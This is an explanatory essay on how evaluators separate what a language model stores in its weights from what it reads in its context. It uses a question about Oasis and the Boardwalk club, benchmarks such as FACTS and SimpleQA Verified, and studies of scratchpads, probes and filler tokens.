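# Labelling and disclosing supplied context when testing what a language model knows

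## Where an answer can come from

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and on the text in front of it when it answers. When a model answers a factual question correctly, the fact may have come from the weights, that text, or both, and the answer looks the same in each case. People who test what a model knows therefore have to control the text it can read during the test, keep track of where that text came from, and tell their readers about it.

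Parametric knowledge is the information that training stores in a model's weights and that the model can use without any supplied text. Context is all the text a model can read while producing an answer, whoever or whatever put it there. The question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" illustrates most of the difficulty of telling the two apart. The answer is Oasis, and the club was in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to introduce a study of facts that models store but cannot always recall.

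### From weights and context to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) sets out the procedure. The whole sequence so far passes through the network once, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a sampler draws one token, the software appends it, and the longer sequence goes through again. In symbols, the model computes

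p(next token | x₁, …, xₙ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the context and θ stands for the weights. Nothing in the expression records where a token came from. "Oasis" can get a high probability because training tied it to the Boardwalk, or because the word stands forty lines further up and the network copies it. It also follows that no answer comes from the weights alone. Even a bare question is context, and its wording does some of the work.

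While it processes text, the network computes activations, the internal numbers that lead from input to output. Supplied text persists in these activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the software stores it as "key" and "value" vectors for use with later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains that the model can use these vectors to answer a new question with no change to its weights. For example, a model that has just read about the Boardwalk can discuss the club for the rest of the session.

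### What the context may hold

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. In many products, the user types only a small part of it, and the scaffold (the software that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds back the results) assembles the rest.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | How it could bear on the Boardwalk question |
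|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | An instruction to act as an expert on Manchester music narrows the field |
| Question | The user or evaluator | "Famous" rules out most bands that ever played a small club |
| Worked examples | The evaluator | Sample answers that all name Manchester bands give a hint |
| Answer options | The evaluator | "Oasis" is on the page, and with four options a blind guess succeeds one time in four |
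| Retrieved documents | Outside authors; a search or database step fetches them | An article may state the answer |
| Tool results | A program that the model calls | A concert database returns a list of early gigs |
| Stored memories of earlier chats | The model or the scaffold, in a past session | A note records that the user asked about Oasis last week |
| Scratchpad | The model, before its final answer | Remarks about the club, true or invented, steer the answer |

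Supplied material is anything that comes from outside the model, and retrieved material is the part of it that a search or database step fetched. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory in Large Language Models* that researchers disagree on whether the documents in a retrieval system count as "external" or "contextual" memory. A document in a database has no effect on the answer until the scaffold puts it, or something drawn from it, into the prompt. From then on, a tester can treat it as context, like everything else in the prompt.

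Stored notes are harder to classify. Anthropic describes agents (models that use tools in a loop) that write notes to a file and load them later. It also describes compaction, in which a model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Suppose an agent reads a web page about the Boardwalk on Monday and saves a note. When it loads the note on Tuesday, its context contains information from the web page in the model's own words.

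A chat model reads its whole context as one token sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the "system", "user" and "assistant" messages are combined into a single string, often with special tokens marking where each message begins. Two chat models built on the same base model can use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. But the markers are a poor guide to where information came from. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for prompts, allows tool results to appear under either the user's role or a role of their own. A developer can also write the first words of the model's reply or scratchpad and let the model continue, so text in the assistant's turn may not have been written by the model.

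A model does not use everything in its context. Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as the context grows longer. Even if a page in the context states the answer, the model may not have used that page to produce it.

### One question, five set-ups

An evaluator who asks the Boardwalk question with no documents and no tools is running a closed-book test. If the model answers "Oasis", it must have drawn the link between club and band from its weights, or made a guess informed by them. For example, a model that places the Boardwalk in Manchester could guess Oasis just because the band is famous. A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because a model may hold a fact and fail to produce it on that occasion. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models on two sets of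 closed-book questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that by default the models do not recall facts as well as they can.

A model given a scratchpad might write that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and that Oasis rehearsed there in the early 1990s, and then answer "Oasis". No outside text was added, so a correct answer still rests on the weights and the question, but it is unclear whether the model recalled the gig or inferred it from related facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models correctly answer simple factual questions that they otherwise almost never get right, and that inventing facts along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely. The scratchpad is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that scratchpad tokens carry the state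 of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning as English is not a faithful explanation of that computation.

In another version the evaluator takes an encyclopedia article about the club and cuts it off just before the band's name. If the model supplies "Oasis", that is good evidence that it stored the fact in some form, since it could recall the fact when given text resembling its training data. But it might still not produce the name in ordinary conversation. The opening also reveals a good deal about the club, such as its city and the years when it was open. An article about the band would give away the answer in its title. To avoid this kind of giveaway, Calderon and colleagues did not build this version for questions that reverse the order of the source text.

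If the context includes a page that states the answer, a correct answer such as "Oasis" could come from that page or from what the model already knew, and the result doesn't show which. A wrong answer is also weak evidence about the model's memory. For every model and dataset in *KScope* (2025), supporting text raised the share of questions answered correctly and consistently, but in some cases it confused models into guessing.

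The last set-up uses counterfactual context, text that the evaluator has altered to state a different answer from the one the model would give from memory. If the page now names Happy Mondays, a model that still answers "Oasis" gives better evidence of recall than in any of the other set-ups, because its answer contradicts the page. A model that answers "Happy Mondays" has followed the page, but may still have the right fact stored. The choice between memory and context depends on more than what the model has stored. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored context that conflicted with what they had learned in training, while *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) investigates how the stated authority of a claim affects the choice. A page can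 also mislead a model without having been altered. Sheffield once had a Boardwalk too, at a venue where the Clash played their first gig, and a model that searched, opened a page about it and answered "the Clash" would have correctly read a page about the wrong venue.

### Two errors and what they cost

An evaluator over-credits a model by counting something it only read as its own knowledge, for example by leaving web search on and reporting the answer "Oasis" as recalled from memory. An evaluator under-credits a model by recording a fact as missing when the model could have recalled it under other conditions. This may happen when the evaluator asks only once and gets "the Stone Roses".

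In factual benchmarks these errors can change how models rank. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) offers 1,000 short questions meant to measure parametric knowledge, and giving the model a search tool would defeat that purpose. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores memory, search and the use of supplied documents separately. Among its fifteen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second from memory, with 63.2% correct, and thirteenth with search, with 63.9%. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory and 67.9% with search, so treating the higher figure as a measure of memory would greatly overstate what the model remembers. The gap between the two figures is not a clean measure of what search adds, because the memory and search tests use different questions. Zhang and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by running the same material with the weights only,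 with offline retrieval and with online retrieval.

The stakes are higher in audits of private or dangerous knowledge, since their results may inform a decision to deploy a model. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined tests in which models appeared to leak email addresses and phone numbers from their training data. Many of the successful prompts already contained most of the target, such as a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number. Once the researchers controlled for such cues, recovery fell to near zero across 32 languages. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the finding is more useful for designing audits than for judging what the largest models retain.

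Tests of unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, face a related difficulty. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that a test can itself put information into the model, through the prompt or through further training, and so make a successful removal look like a failure. They conclude that current tests may also make a failed removal look like a success. In a safety audit this second mistake is worse, because the auditor certifies that hazardous knowledge is gone when it is only hard to bring out. They propose keeping the information that a test injects to a minimum.

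Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, can also make both errors. Some of their tools turn activations into sentences. If the model was just given a page on the Boardwalk and the tool outputs "Oasis", the tool may have recovered nothing beyond the page. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on one group of tests, a baseline given only the input text matched or beat such tools. Researchers who look only at outputs risk under-crediting the model. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents an extreme case in which a model scores perfectly on an internal measure of knowing an answer but is highly unlikely to generate that answer even once in repeated sampling.

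### Withholding, labelling and disclosing

Evaluators can guard against these errors in several ways, which are easily confused. One is withholding, which means keeping material out of the context, for example by switching off search or removing the answer options. Withholding changes what the test measures.

Labelling means attaching a provenance label, which records where a piece of text came from. The label can go in the prompt, where the model reads it, or only in the transcript, the full record of the run's prompts, scratchpad, tool calls, tool results and answer. A label in the prompt is itself context, so marking the Boardwalk page "from an unreliable fan site" there might change the answer, while adding the same words only to the analyst's copy of the transcript cannot.

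Disclosing means telling the readers of a result what the model could read. It doesn't change the run, but it lets others judge the score. A laboratory might disclose that search was on without labelling which answers drew on it, or label every passage and then publish only a percentage.

Withholding context from a model doesn't remove what it learned in training. If the training data included a test's questions and answers, making the test closed-book doesn't prevent the model from using them. This is training-data contamination. It differs from ordinary learning because the model has learned the answer key, whereas a test of memory is meant to detect facts learned from sources such as articles. Cheng and colleagues made sure that Wikipedia supports every answer in their memory test, because they wanted facts that models had probably seen in training, but they keep half of its 2,104 questions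 private to limit overfitting.

Material that a model encounters during a test enters through its context and lasts for that run. In search-time contamination, for example, a search returns the test's own questions or answers. Turning off search prevents this but does not address contaminated training data. A complete transcript shows which pages the model opened, but an auditor needs other evidence to determine what was in the training data.

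## Four views of what counts as the model's own knowledge

Whether an evaluator gives a model too much or too little credit depends on what counts as the model's knowledge, and most researchers don't say what they count. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defining Knowledge* that language model researchers use the word "knowledge" rather loosely. Four views appear in the published work, and each leads to a different test.

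| View | What counts as the model's knowledge | Supplied material | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only | What the model answers directly | Withhold it | Withhold it |
| Output | Whatever the model can write from the question alone | Withhold it | Allow it |
| Activations | What the internal states encode, even if the model never says it | Withhold documents, but supply candidate answers | Unnecessary |
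| System | What the model and its tools can answer together | Allow it and label it | Allow it and label it |

### Only what comes straight from the weights

This view predates chat models. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) compared language models with databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). It counts a model as knowing a fact if the model can fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ____". The paper's test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. BERT-large, the strongest model tested, put the right word in its top ten for 57.1% of a set of general questions, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a purpose-trained system had extracted from text. BERT filled in a missing word and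 wrote nothing else, so the test needed no rule against using a scratchpad.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template per relation by hand. They treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because other wordings did better or worse for some relations.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences and called the task closed-book question answering. Question-answering systems at the time usually received an article containing the answer or searched for one. Roberts and colleagues instead trained Google's T5 models further on questions and answers alone, then tested them on new questions without any articles. They compare this to an exam that a student has to memorise everything for. Their best model had around 11 billion parameters and some extra training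 on filling in names and dates. It scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, a set of web queries, slightly above the 42.4 of the best system that could look things up. On Natural Questions, another set of web queries, it scored 35.2, compared with 41.5 for the best system that could look things up.

The case for the weights-only view is that it isolates what training put into the model. A correct answer from a model given a page that states the answer is weak evidence of what the model has stored. A scratchpad lets reasoning skill affect the result, and that skill can differ between two models that hold the same facts. Direct answers to bare questions are also easy to collect and compare.

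Closed-book scores change as expected when researchers control the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training data is known. Larger models scored higher, and models of every size did better on questions that the training data supported. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead tested models trained on anonymised text, which gave them little chance to learn facts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8% on LAMA, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart.

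An evaluator who holds this view switches off search, removes documents and answer options, and has the model answer immediately. On the Boardwalk question, "Oasis" counts only if the model writes it with no preamble.

But the score also depends on how the evaluator picks the model's tokens and marks its answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. In the rest, the model had phrased the answer differently or given a correct answer missing from the key, or nobody could have answered the question without more information. Correcting for this raised the model's score on Natural Questions from the thirties to 57.8.

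El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, went further and restricted the tokens the model could pick, so that it could write only names from a list. They left the weights and the question unchanged. On 19,137 questions, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models store.

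That is probably right in part, but the list also supplies information. It contains everything that a knowledge base records for the relation, such as every material that any listed structure is made of. When asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of, a model answered "marble", which did not match the answer key. With the list, it answered "Tuckahoe marble". The model may have known which marble it was, or the list may have left it few marbles to choose from. An auditor who reads only the prompt would miss the list, because it never enters the context.

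### Whatever the model can produce from the question alone

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a model from the same generation as T5, had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about the details it had remembered. One suggested remedy was to ask models explicitly to recall relevant knowledge while answering. Today's reasoning models do something like this by default, and on the output view, whatever they produce this way counts as the model's own knowledge.

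Holders of this view can argue that the same weights produce both the scratchpad and the answer, with nothing added from outside. Even a short answer depends on text the model has already written. When a model writes "Tuckahoe marble", it picks "marble" with "Tuckahoe" already in its context. An evaluator who bans the scratchpad therefore has to say how many tokens of the model's own text are too many, and any number looks arbitrary. The argument also matters in audits. If a model can write out someone's phone number after two paragraphs of thinking, that person will not care that it could not do so at once.

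So the evaluator withholds documents, tools, worked examples and answer options, but lets the model think and keeps the scratchpad in the transcript. *Thinking to Recall* reported gains from reasoning, which is the kind of evidence that favours this policy.

One drawback is that the score no longer measures recall alone, since the model may have inferred "Oasis" from related facts. A defender could reasonably reply that a conclusion the model draws from its own stored facts is still its own knowledge, but two models with the same score may then have stored quite different amounts.

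A harder problem is that "can produce" sets no limit on the number of attempts. *Inside-Out* asked three models obscure questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. When each model answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step, it was right 21.2% of the time on average. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and gave credit if any of them was correct, the average rose to 44.3%. They suggest that guessing could account for some of the additional successes. A model that names a different car company each time will eventually name the right one. Evaluators call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k, and an evaluator who takes the output view has to choose and justify k.

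### What the activations encode

A model may hold information that it does not state, much as people often recognise a name they could not recall. *Inside-Out* draws this comparison, and also cites the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. A model's answer depends on the wording of the question and the rule for picking tokens, so if its knowledge is steadier than its answers, it makes sense to look for it in the activations. Safety is another reason to look there, because information the model does not state could surface unexpectedly later.

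*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, the researchers take every pair made of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer b, and give each answer a score S. Then

K(q) = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) ÷ (number of pairs)

A K of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which counts as full knowledge. The meaning of K depends on where S comes from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, and another, P(True), is the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives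 a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. An illustration uses six candidates, two right and four wrong, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by Gemma-2-9B's probability of writing them put "BMW" first and ordered only three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. P(True) ordered five pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", although it did write "Volvo".

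The full study used about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the reference answer where it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer. In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe measured more knowledge than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but still had a K of 1.

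These numbers are good evidence that such models encode more than their outputs show. It is unclear how far the result extends to current models, because the method takes so much computation that the researchers tested only small ones. They also used only one phrasing per question. Each candidate answer is in the context when the probe scores it, so the test measures recognition, like a multiple-choice exam with very many options. A model could pass it and still be no use to someone who doesn't already have the answer. An evaluator who takes the activations view withholds documents and doesn't need a scratchpad, but must supply candidate answers, disclose having done so, and have access to the model's internals.

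AI safety researchers call the wider problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it internally represents, including when its ordinary answers do not reveal it. *Inside-Out* deals with a comparatively easy case, because the researchers had an answer key for training and checking the probe. No such key exists when humans cannot tell which answers are true.

### The model together with its tools

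Most people who ask an assistant a question want a correct answer and don't mind whether it came from the weights or a web page. On the system view, evaluators should therefore test the whole system that people will use. Roberts and colleagues, who did much to establish closed-book testing, gave some of the reasons for this view themselves. Their model could not show where an answer came from, invented plausible answers when it was unsure, and offered no direct way to update or remove a fact. Systems that look things up usually give some indication of their sources.

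*Knowledgeless Language Models* takes this reasoning to its conclusion. It describes an attempt to keep facts out of models' weights so that they would rely on supplied evidence. When answering from a supplied passage, these models matched their confidence to their accuracy better than ordinary models did, with an average calibration error of 0.091 against 0.128. For such a model, a closed-book score near zero is the intended result rather than a fault.

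If a test doesn't have to exclude any source of information, it has to label every source, or the score can't be interpreted. The FACTS Leaderboard, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, does some of this labelling by testing each model in separate parts. In the closed-book Parametric part, the model gets a question and no external tools. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives the example "Who played harmonica on 'The Rockford Files' theme song?" In the Search part, every model uses the same search engine, and the software adds the results to the model's context. In the Grounding part, the model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from it, and other models judge whether the document supports each claim in the answer.

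Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on Parametric, 83.8% on Search and 69.0% on Grounding. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%, 73.2% and 62.1%. The gap between them is moderate for someone who will use the model with search, but very large for someone who will use it offline. This difference is lost in the headline FACTS score, which averages the three figures with a fourth, for questions about images. Cheng and colleagues say the separate scores are more informative.

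Labelling the Search part as a test of search doesn't show where each answer came from. A model may answer from memory, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for models with different training data. About half of the Search questions belong to a set built from facts in Wikipedia, in which the researchers replaced the main name with a description from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. For example, "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". On an early version of that set, Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The researchers later removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, but a model that remembers more may still know some of the remaining answers. An evaluator who wanted to identify the answers that depended on search would have to start from the transcript of each one.

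The Parametric part also leaves open the question that divides the weights-only view from the output view. Cheng and colleagues bar external tools but set no rule on scratchpads. Their main results list "Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking" alongside models without the "Thinking" label, so the column may mix scores from models that reasoned at length with scores from models that answered immediately.

The published scores are a year old, and newer models have replaced those in the table. AA-Omniscience, a different test run by the company Artificial Analysis, gives a rough idea of recall since then. It tracks both knowledge and invented answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. That score cannot be compared with a FACTS percentage because the two tests use different scales.

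### When the same fact is stored more than once

All four views become harder to apply if a model can know a fact for one kind of question but not for another. A well-designed database gives the same capital of France however it is queried. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that language models often don't have this consistency.

Their first experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, through 105 saved stages of its training. They tested 230 facts, such as capitals and official languages, in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. Suppose that all formats draw on one shared store. Then once the model can retrieve a fact in some format, and is generally competent at another, it should be able to retrieve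 the fact there too. In symbols, if E(f, t) is the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t,

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, t̄), E(·, t) )

where t̄ stands for any format other than t, and E(·, t) is the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves at least a quarter of the facts in format t. Of 1,031 cases that could test the prediction, 47.9% broke it. For a 32-billion-parameter model the figure was 50.3%, so greater size did not help.

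Transfer between formats was also lopsided. Facts that the model could already write out as answers usually became available in other formats, with transfer rates of 40% to 90%. Facts that it could only pick from options or judge true or false often did not, with transfer rates of 3% to 42%. These rates exclude transfer to true-or-false questions.

In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads responsible for each fact in each format. Removing the set would damage that fact in that format and leave everything else intact. They found such sets in four models. On official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

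The model could still have a single store with several routes leading out of it, in which case the experiment removed routes. Elhelo and colleagues tried to address this kind of concern by hiding the subject of the question ("France" became "xx") and copying in the activations of the chosen components from a normal run. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. But components on a route would also carry the fact during a normal run, so the two interpretations remain hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that other parameters may contribute, and that their results mainly describe well-known facts of a simple form. The distinction makes little difference to an evaluator, because under either interpretation a model can fail in one format and succeed in another.

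The weights-only view is affected most, because its holders want to say that a model knows a fact, but a single closed-book question now shows only that the model can retrieve the fact in that format. Petroni and colleagues' lower bound still holds, but the true figure may be well above it. Researchers can address this by asking in several formats and reporting the result for each, though multiple choice reintroduces the answer options that this view excludes.

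The finding is more encouraging for the output view. Elhelo and colleagues repeated the removals but let the model reason before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, Gemma-2-9B lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy when it answered directly without a format's own components, and 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. When they removed the components for a different format instead, reasoning increased the loss, from at most 8% for direct answers to between 11% and 31%. Reasoning seems to give the model access to what it stored for other formats, so the results of a test that allows it depend less on the format the evaluator chose.

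The activations view needs some restating. *Inside-Out* found that asking a model to judge a candidate answer always revealed more knowledge than measuring its probability of writing that answer. If models store facts separately for judging and for writing, some of the knowledge that looks hidden may belong to a different task. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe also did better than asking the model to judge. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same facts. Still, a report should name the format on which a probe was trained.

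This is least damaging to the system view, whose supporters never claimed that there is a single store. But the labels need an extra entry for question format. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on short open questions, and it might score higher or lower on true-or-false questions about the same facts.

### What philosophers' definitions would require

Fierro and colleagues take five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and turn each into a condition that an evaluator could try to check in a language model.

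| Definition | A model knows a statement if… | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | it is true, and the model is confident of it and of all that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Ask about the implications too |
| Justified true belief | it is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification | Trace it to training data, or check the steps of a scratchpad |
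| Knowledge as a basic notion | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None recommended |
| Intellectual virtue | it is true, and the model believes it only because of a concern for truth | Show that the answer rests on reliable data |
| Predictive success | the model probably has coherent true belief in it and in the relevant things that follow | Ask about a sample of relevant implications |

They test some of these definitions on the statement that platypuses are mammals. Llama-3-8B agreed with the statement, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those last two answers together contradict the statement, so the model does not know it by the strictest definition. It does know it by the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. It also meets the justification requirement, because its step-by-step explanation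 was sound.

LAMA and most later tests check only whether the model answers one question correctly. FACTS Parametric deliberately asks for one isolated fact at a time, and *Inside-Out* lists ignoring related facts as one of its limitations. The usual tests on all four views are therefore too lenient if knowledge requires coherent beliefs. But coherence may be a demanding standard. Augenstein describes conflicts within a model's memory that arise when training documents contradict each other and can make its answers unstable.

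The definitions do not match the four views. A scratchpad, which the weights-only view excludes, can serve as the justification for a justified belief if somebody verifies the steps. Under Fierro and colleagues' virtue definition, a model can also know something it inferred from reliable text in its context, if the evaluator can show that it used that text. None of the five definitions requires the fact to have been in the weights beforehand. Evaluators add that condition because they want to know what training put into the model or what an audit might miss.

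Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Majorities in both groups agreed with the virtue definition, which is among the hardest to test. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. The survey dates from 2024, so these opinions are about much weaker models than today's.

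### Questions of fact between the views

Part of the disagreement is about purposes, and no experiment will end it. A privacy auditor and a company choosing a search assistant can both be right to use different tests. But each view also rests on assumptions about how models behave, and these are open to evidence:

- Does a scratchpad bring out facts that the weights already hold, or does it let the model work out or guess answers that it never stored? The output view is much more attractive if it mostly brings them out.
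- How much of the answer do the question, the examples, the answer options and the marking rules supply, even in a test that counts as closed-book?
- Can an evaluator keep outside material away from a model in practice, particularly one that searches the web?
- If both the weights and a supplied page contain the answer, can the model's behaviour or its activations show which one it used? Without some such method, a label on the page records only that the model could have read it.
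- Do probes, and tools that put activations into words, pick up what the model stored in training, or what it has just read?
- Can the model itself report where its answer came from, and does marking the sources in its prompt help it to do so?

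## Does a scratchpad add information or bring out what is stored?

A scratchpad adds no outside information, but it can still turn a wrong answer into a right one. On the Boardwalk question, the model may recall the gig, or infer the answer from other facts. It may need more processing before it answers, regardless of what the scratchpad contains. Or the scratchpad may make its answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is right by luck. Only recall of the gig shows that the model had stored that fact.

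Two studies from early 2026, *Thinking to Recall* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, try to distinguish between these explanations. They share two authors and both use Gemini models to grade answers, so they are not fully independent.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues used models that can answer either directly or after writing a scratchpad, so they could switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on two closed-book sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA Verified, and the other came from EntityQuestions and covered the same four subjects as *Inside-Out*: spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They picked these subjects because each has many possible answers and is hard to guess.

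Each model answered each question up to 100 times in each mode, and the researchers compared the modes by pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers is correct. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If c of the n sampled answers to a question are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

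where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers to the Boardwalk question are "Oasis". Pass@1 is then 2%, pass@10 is about 19% and pass@50 is about 75%.

Large values of k, the number of attempts allowed per question, suit a study of what a model can reach at all, but they also let a model succeed by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a model that reached a perfect pass@k on a maths test with 8,192 attempts, because the test had only 30 different answers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* recommends values of k between 2 and 32.

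Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. To express the whole curve as one number, Gekhman and colleagues defined a measure of reasoning effectiveness:

Ω(N) = Σ k · [pass@k(on) − pass@k(off)] ÷ pass@k(off), divided by Σ k

with both sums running from k = 1 to N, and N set to 100. It is a weighted average of the percentage improvement at each k, and the weight is k itself. About three quarters of the total weight therefore falls on values of k above 50. That fits the aim of finding the limits of recall, but it makes Ω a poor guide to what a user who asks once will notice. Ω also tends to be large where the score without reasoning is low, since it divides by that score.

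Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three models. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that weaker models can recall less of their stored knowledge when they answer directly. The pattern may not extend to very small models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with reasoning allowed and with the scratchpad forced to be empty. Reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's only from 11.8% to 12.7%. A model that small may have stored little knowledge for a scratchpad to bring out.

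If reasoning helped mainly by breaking questions into steps, complex questions should gain more from it. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign of this in SimpleQA Verified, but about 90% of its questions involve a single step, which left too few complex ones to rule out a moderate difference.

### Filler instead of reasoning

To test whether the words of a scratchpad matter, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each scratchpad that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Although this filler contains no facts, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

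The model might do better in reasoning mode for other reasons, for example because its training included more examples in that mode. To control for this, the researchers also ran a version in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The long filler consistently did better than the single phrase. These two versions differ only in length, so the gap between them is the clearest evidence that extra computation helps. The rise from 0.206 to 0.262 is weaker evidence because it includes any benefit of the mode itself.

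On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. No amount of filler fully matched real reasoning, but it came close on a single attempt. In a later analysis that left out a few dozen questions from each set, ordinary reasoning gave the right answer 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, so filler seems to have produced most of the single-attempt gain.

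One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, Gemini answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its scratchpad contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run. Gemini also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but it answered incorrectly when given the single phrase.

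*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found clear gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and looked at what happens inside them. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when there was filler between the question and the answer. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model cannot work on a question it has not yet read.

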